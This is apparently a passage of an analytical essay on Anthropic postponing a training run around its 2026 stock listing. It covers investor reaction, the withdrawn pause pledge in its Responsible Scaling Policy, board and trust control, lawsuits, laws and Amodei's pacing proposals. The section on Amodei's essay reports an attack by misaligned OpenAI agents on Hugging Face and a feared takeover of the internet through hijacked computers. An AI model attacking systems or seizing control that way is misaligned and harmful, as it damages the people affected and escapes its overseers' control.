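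Anthropic's shares weren't trading yet on 26 October, so there was no share price to react. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as Anthropic's eventual value, had marked the company down by about 4% because of the third-quarter revenue figure. Parekh reports that some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion earlier, and also mentions this in connection with slower growth. Neither links the fall to the delay.

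The jump in the share price when trading began on 19 November isn't evidence about the delay either. The disclosure had been public for more than three weeks, so anyone who cared about it had already taken it into account when the banks set the offer price. Such a jump mostly means that the banks set that price well below what other buyers would pay.

The closest thing to a test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced the November postponement. The shares rose roughly 7% at the open, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing, as 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24. That added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value and brought it to $1.42 trillion. (The IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, at a lower share price,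 presumably counted more shares.)

Other things may have pushed the shares up, so their rise doesn't show that investors like delays. The shares had fallen below the IPO price the week before, and 정 thinks that bargain hunters contributed to the rise. Other AI shares rose the same day, Alphabet's by 7.4%. There was also news about what Anthropic's models could do. Rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found ways to defeat encryption, and Reuters reported that it had discovered a weakness in one encryption technology. An investor who believed this might well have bought the shares despite the delay.

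정 also mentions the view that stronger safety measures had made investors trust the company more. That may be right, and the rise at least makes it unlikely that investors thought a six-week delay would ruin Anthropic's position. But share prices are a poor way to measure a cost this small. A 1% move in Anthropic's market value is about $14 billion, seven times the loss from being one month behind for a full quarter.

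## Whether anything obliges Anthropic to delay training again

Almost nothing would force Anthropic to delay training again, although it could evidently tolerate starting a run a few weeks late. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) once included a promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind, but the company withdrew that promise in February 2026, before the November postponement and probably before the delay.

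### The pledge to stop training

In its first RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if their abilities outran the safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on who could stop Anthropic from building its next model, quotes the passage and points out that in the same document Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

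Later versions were more explicit. Anthropic describes the October 2024 version as maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 2.2, from May 2025, applied this to theft. If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, staff had to check the abilities of newer models during pretraining and pause any run whose model was at least as capable as the first. Anthropic could deploy or store a model past a danger threshold only with the required safeguards, or with temporary measures if it could not introduce those safeguards at once.

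This was the closest Anthropic has come to a rule requiring the kind of delay it disclosed in its prospectus. The rule probably wouldn't have required that delay, because Anthropic says it has met ASL-3 since May 2025. It could have required one for a model that needed stronger security than ASL-3.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that the company blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

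Kaplan's argument is strongest against a long halt. If Anthropic stopped for two years, its competitors would build the dangerous models anyway, and Anthropic would have no frontier models for safety research. Both problems are small in a six-week delay. The argument also applies poorly to theft. A company that secures its own weights keeps one dangerous model from thieves even if no competitor does the same, although a determined thief might then go after a competitor's model.

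People still disagree about how firm the pledge was. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might, but concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the comments on its LessWrong version, a critic replies that the old text clearly set out when Anthropic would pause, and that Anthropic could have said so if the commitment had depended on what other companies did.

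The policy read the way the critic says, but the employee is right about how much it bound the company. Outsiders seem to have noticed the difference. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a prediction market on whether the policy would ever lead Anthropic to pause, where the odds fell from about a third to 2%. Williams and Freund think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

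### The policy in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version, took effect on 8 July. It still includes promises to delay development, but they depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
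| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to increase further. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would bring two years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase.

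The threshold may be close. In November METR, a nonprofit whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). But Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. In July it added that if the overall pace is steady or slowing, progress does not count just because it is faster than it would have been without AI. METR may have measured the speedup against progress without AI.

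Crossing the threshold still wouldn't be enough to oblige Anthropic to delay. In a passage Lotz quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. And a single competitor with weak safeguards would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. The promises apply mainly when Anthropic would lose little by waiting, because it is far ahead or because everyone else is being careful. This follows from Kaplan's reasoning, but it means the promises don't cover the close race Anthropic is in.

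In every other situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added a statement to this effect on 2 April, at about the time its security effort began, and called the update mostly a clarification. Both the delay and the November postponement fit this wording, but Anthropic could also satisfy it by considering a delay and then starting on time.

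The policy is also easy to change. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July.

### Who could order a delay, or block one

The decision normally starts with management. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions about developing models, and the officer and Amodei together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board directs the company's business under Delaware law, so a majority of directors could order Amodei to postpone a training run, or to start one he wanted to postpone.

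Anthropic's directors have a duty to weigh profit against the company's public purpose, which Anthropic gives as responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could cite that purpose in favour of a delay, or against one on the grounds that a less careful company would take the lead.

The Trust cannot set a training schedule, but because it chooses most of the board, it could replace directors who refused to order a delay. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, its appointees first became a majority on 14 April, when Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board. The essay distinguishes the Trust's growing power to oversee existing models from the authority to decide whether Anthropic builds the next one.

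The Trust has something close to a veto under the RSP. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report that makes that argument. But Risk Reports cover models that people are already using, inside or outside the company, so they would not cover a model whose pretraining hasn't started.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote matters less here, because a training date doesn't normally go to shareholders. Their influence comes more from their jobs, since Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. If the founders and the Trust seriously disagreed about a delay, employees could matter a great deal, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic wrote in August that many employees had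 signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing, and many of them presumably own shares.

Outside investors have much less influence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public. Strategic business partners hold most of another class, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Those partners can't vote down a delay, but a company that has already promised to pay for chips has a reason to use them.

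*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that this structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, while concentrating authority in a small group. It also prevents investors who want more caution from forcing the founders to delay training.

### Whether a shareholder could sue

A shareholder could sue over a delay, or over a failure to delay, but would probably lose either case.

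Delaware lets shareholders sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests they are supposed to balance. In a listed company, the people suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million would buy about 18,800 shares, so any large fund could qualify.

Winning a lawsuit against the directors is much harder. The law protects directors who were properly informed and had no personal conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved their decision. Postponing a training run by six weeks to protect the company's most valuable asset easily passes that test. Starting on time probably would too, if the directors had seen a report saying that the existing security was adequate.

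Someone who owns no shares but fears a stolen model could not bring this kind of suit. The directors must consider the people the company affects, but the law gives those people no right to enforce that duty. If a model injured them, they could sue Anthropic under ordinary liability law. The risk of such suits might make Anthropic more careful, but liability law doesn't specify when it may train. Amodei wants AI legislation to leave this liability intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability cannot ensure safety on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

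Shareholders would have a better chance if they sued over what Anthropic told them about a delay. If the company promised investors not to train a model until it had finished specific security work, and then quietly began early, it could face a claim that it misled them. Amodei's promise to extend the November postponement if necessary is much vaguer, because it depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. It would be hard to prove in court that the company had been dissatisfied.

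### Laws in force by December 2026

No US federal law requires a developer to delay training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic has a document separate from the RSP for complying with laws like this. Since the company writes the framework and may revise it, California could enforce a delay only if the framework required one.

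European Union law comes closer to requiring a delay. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the machines they run on against cyberattack. Under a code of practice that Anthropic signed in 2025, developers agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A developer that knew its cluster was badly protected would therefore have a legal reason to secure it before training. But the company makes the first judgement about both security and risk, and neither the Act nor the code sets a waiting period. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the European approach with American state bills, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and on what the rules should cover.

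The US government has shown that it can stop Anthropic without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The order was aimed at access to finished models, but a similar one could slow training of a new model, because Anthropic's staff rely on its existing models for much of their work.

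*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts this with a "governed pause", which would apply to building the next model, take effect before its release, and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. Anthropic's delay fits this description, except that it followed no such rule. LawAI, which publishes research on law and AI, objects that the government has relied on powers never designed for frontier AI and given the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to replace those powers with legislation.

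Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill came out of a discussion draft that was 269 pages long and only seven weeks old, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. It provides for licensed organisations to verify developers' work independently and defines an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it was not law when Stanton wrote on 30 November. Democrats will take control of both houses in January, though Stanton thinks President Trump may not welcome new rules.

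### What Amodei wants the law to require

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

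Amodei's plan did not include an obligation to stop, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving those evaluators access. The evaluators can report a company that breaks its promises, which makes it riskier to claim caution falsely, but they cannot order a company to delay training.

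The rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments. Amodei said some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and would need government support. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. An agreement to delay training would be legally safer with explicit permission from Congress, and would need a way to deal with a company that refused to join.

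In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a new frontier model could help improve its successors. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's current wait is 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition. Anthropic may also be willing to wait longer if its competitors have to wait too. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

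This waiting period wouldn't require another delay like the one described in the prospectus. It restricts what a finished model may do, and engineers could still start pretraining the next model without that model's help.

Amodei has also suggested stronger rules that would affect training directly. Johnson reports that he considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but was more enthusiastic about blocking them from training and deploying new models until they had suitable safeguards. The second rule would let a company start training sooner if it finished its safety work sooner, giving it a reason to get better at safety, whereas a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike. Amodei suggested that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was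 warranted.

A law like that could require Anthropic to do what it chose to do in November. It would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, so much of Kaplan's objection to pausing alone would no longer apply, though Anthropic's worry about China would remain.

### Whether a voluntary delay can survive market pressure

Sceptics think Anthropic will give up voluntary restraint when it becomes expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He argues that new technologies tend to develop in whatever way is most profitable unless regulation changes the incentives. He also notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was in the lead. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that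 applies to everyone.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the RSP weakened as Anthropic's valuation rose, from about $4 billion when it published the first policy to $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. The correlation is suggestive, but Anthropic was growing so quickly that any change it made would have coincided with a higher valuation.

The essay argues more convincingly that a company has little commercial reason to postpone a training run nobody knows about if customers and investors reward only the restraint they can see. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, it lost a $200 million contract, but the public dispute strengthened its reputation with companies that wanted an AI supplier they could trust. Its promises about training attracted much less attention. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score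 from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, but investors kept paying more for the company.

The best reply is that Anthropic announced the November postponement 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares were only just back above the offer price, so a chief executive worried mainly about new shareholders had good reason to start the run on time and say nothing. Amodei instead announced the postponement and said it might last longer.

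But this doesn't show that Anthropic can resist market pressure for long. The decision to postpone the run may well have come before the listing, when Anthropic had no public shareholders, and people who bought shares later couldn't have reversed it. The postponement is good evidence that the founders were willing to wait six weeks, but weaker evidence of what they would do if a rival took many of their customers or they needed to raise more money for chips.

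The delay is also a single case, in which Anthropic chose the length of the wait and will decide whether it has done enough to begin training. A harder test would be to extend the wait in January after a competitor had released a much better model. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no criteria for deciding that.

OpenAI's rule for pausing a training run after an unresolved alarm, which Forlini described, is more specific than Anthropic's promise to consider pausing. But OpenAI wrote that rule for itself, and it covers only runs already under way.
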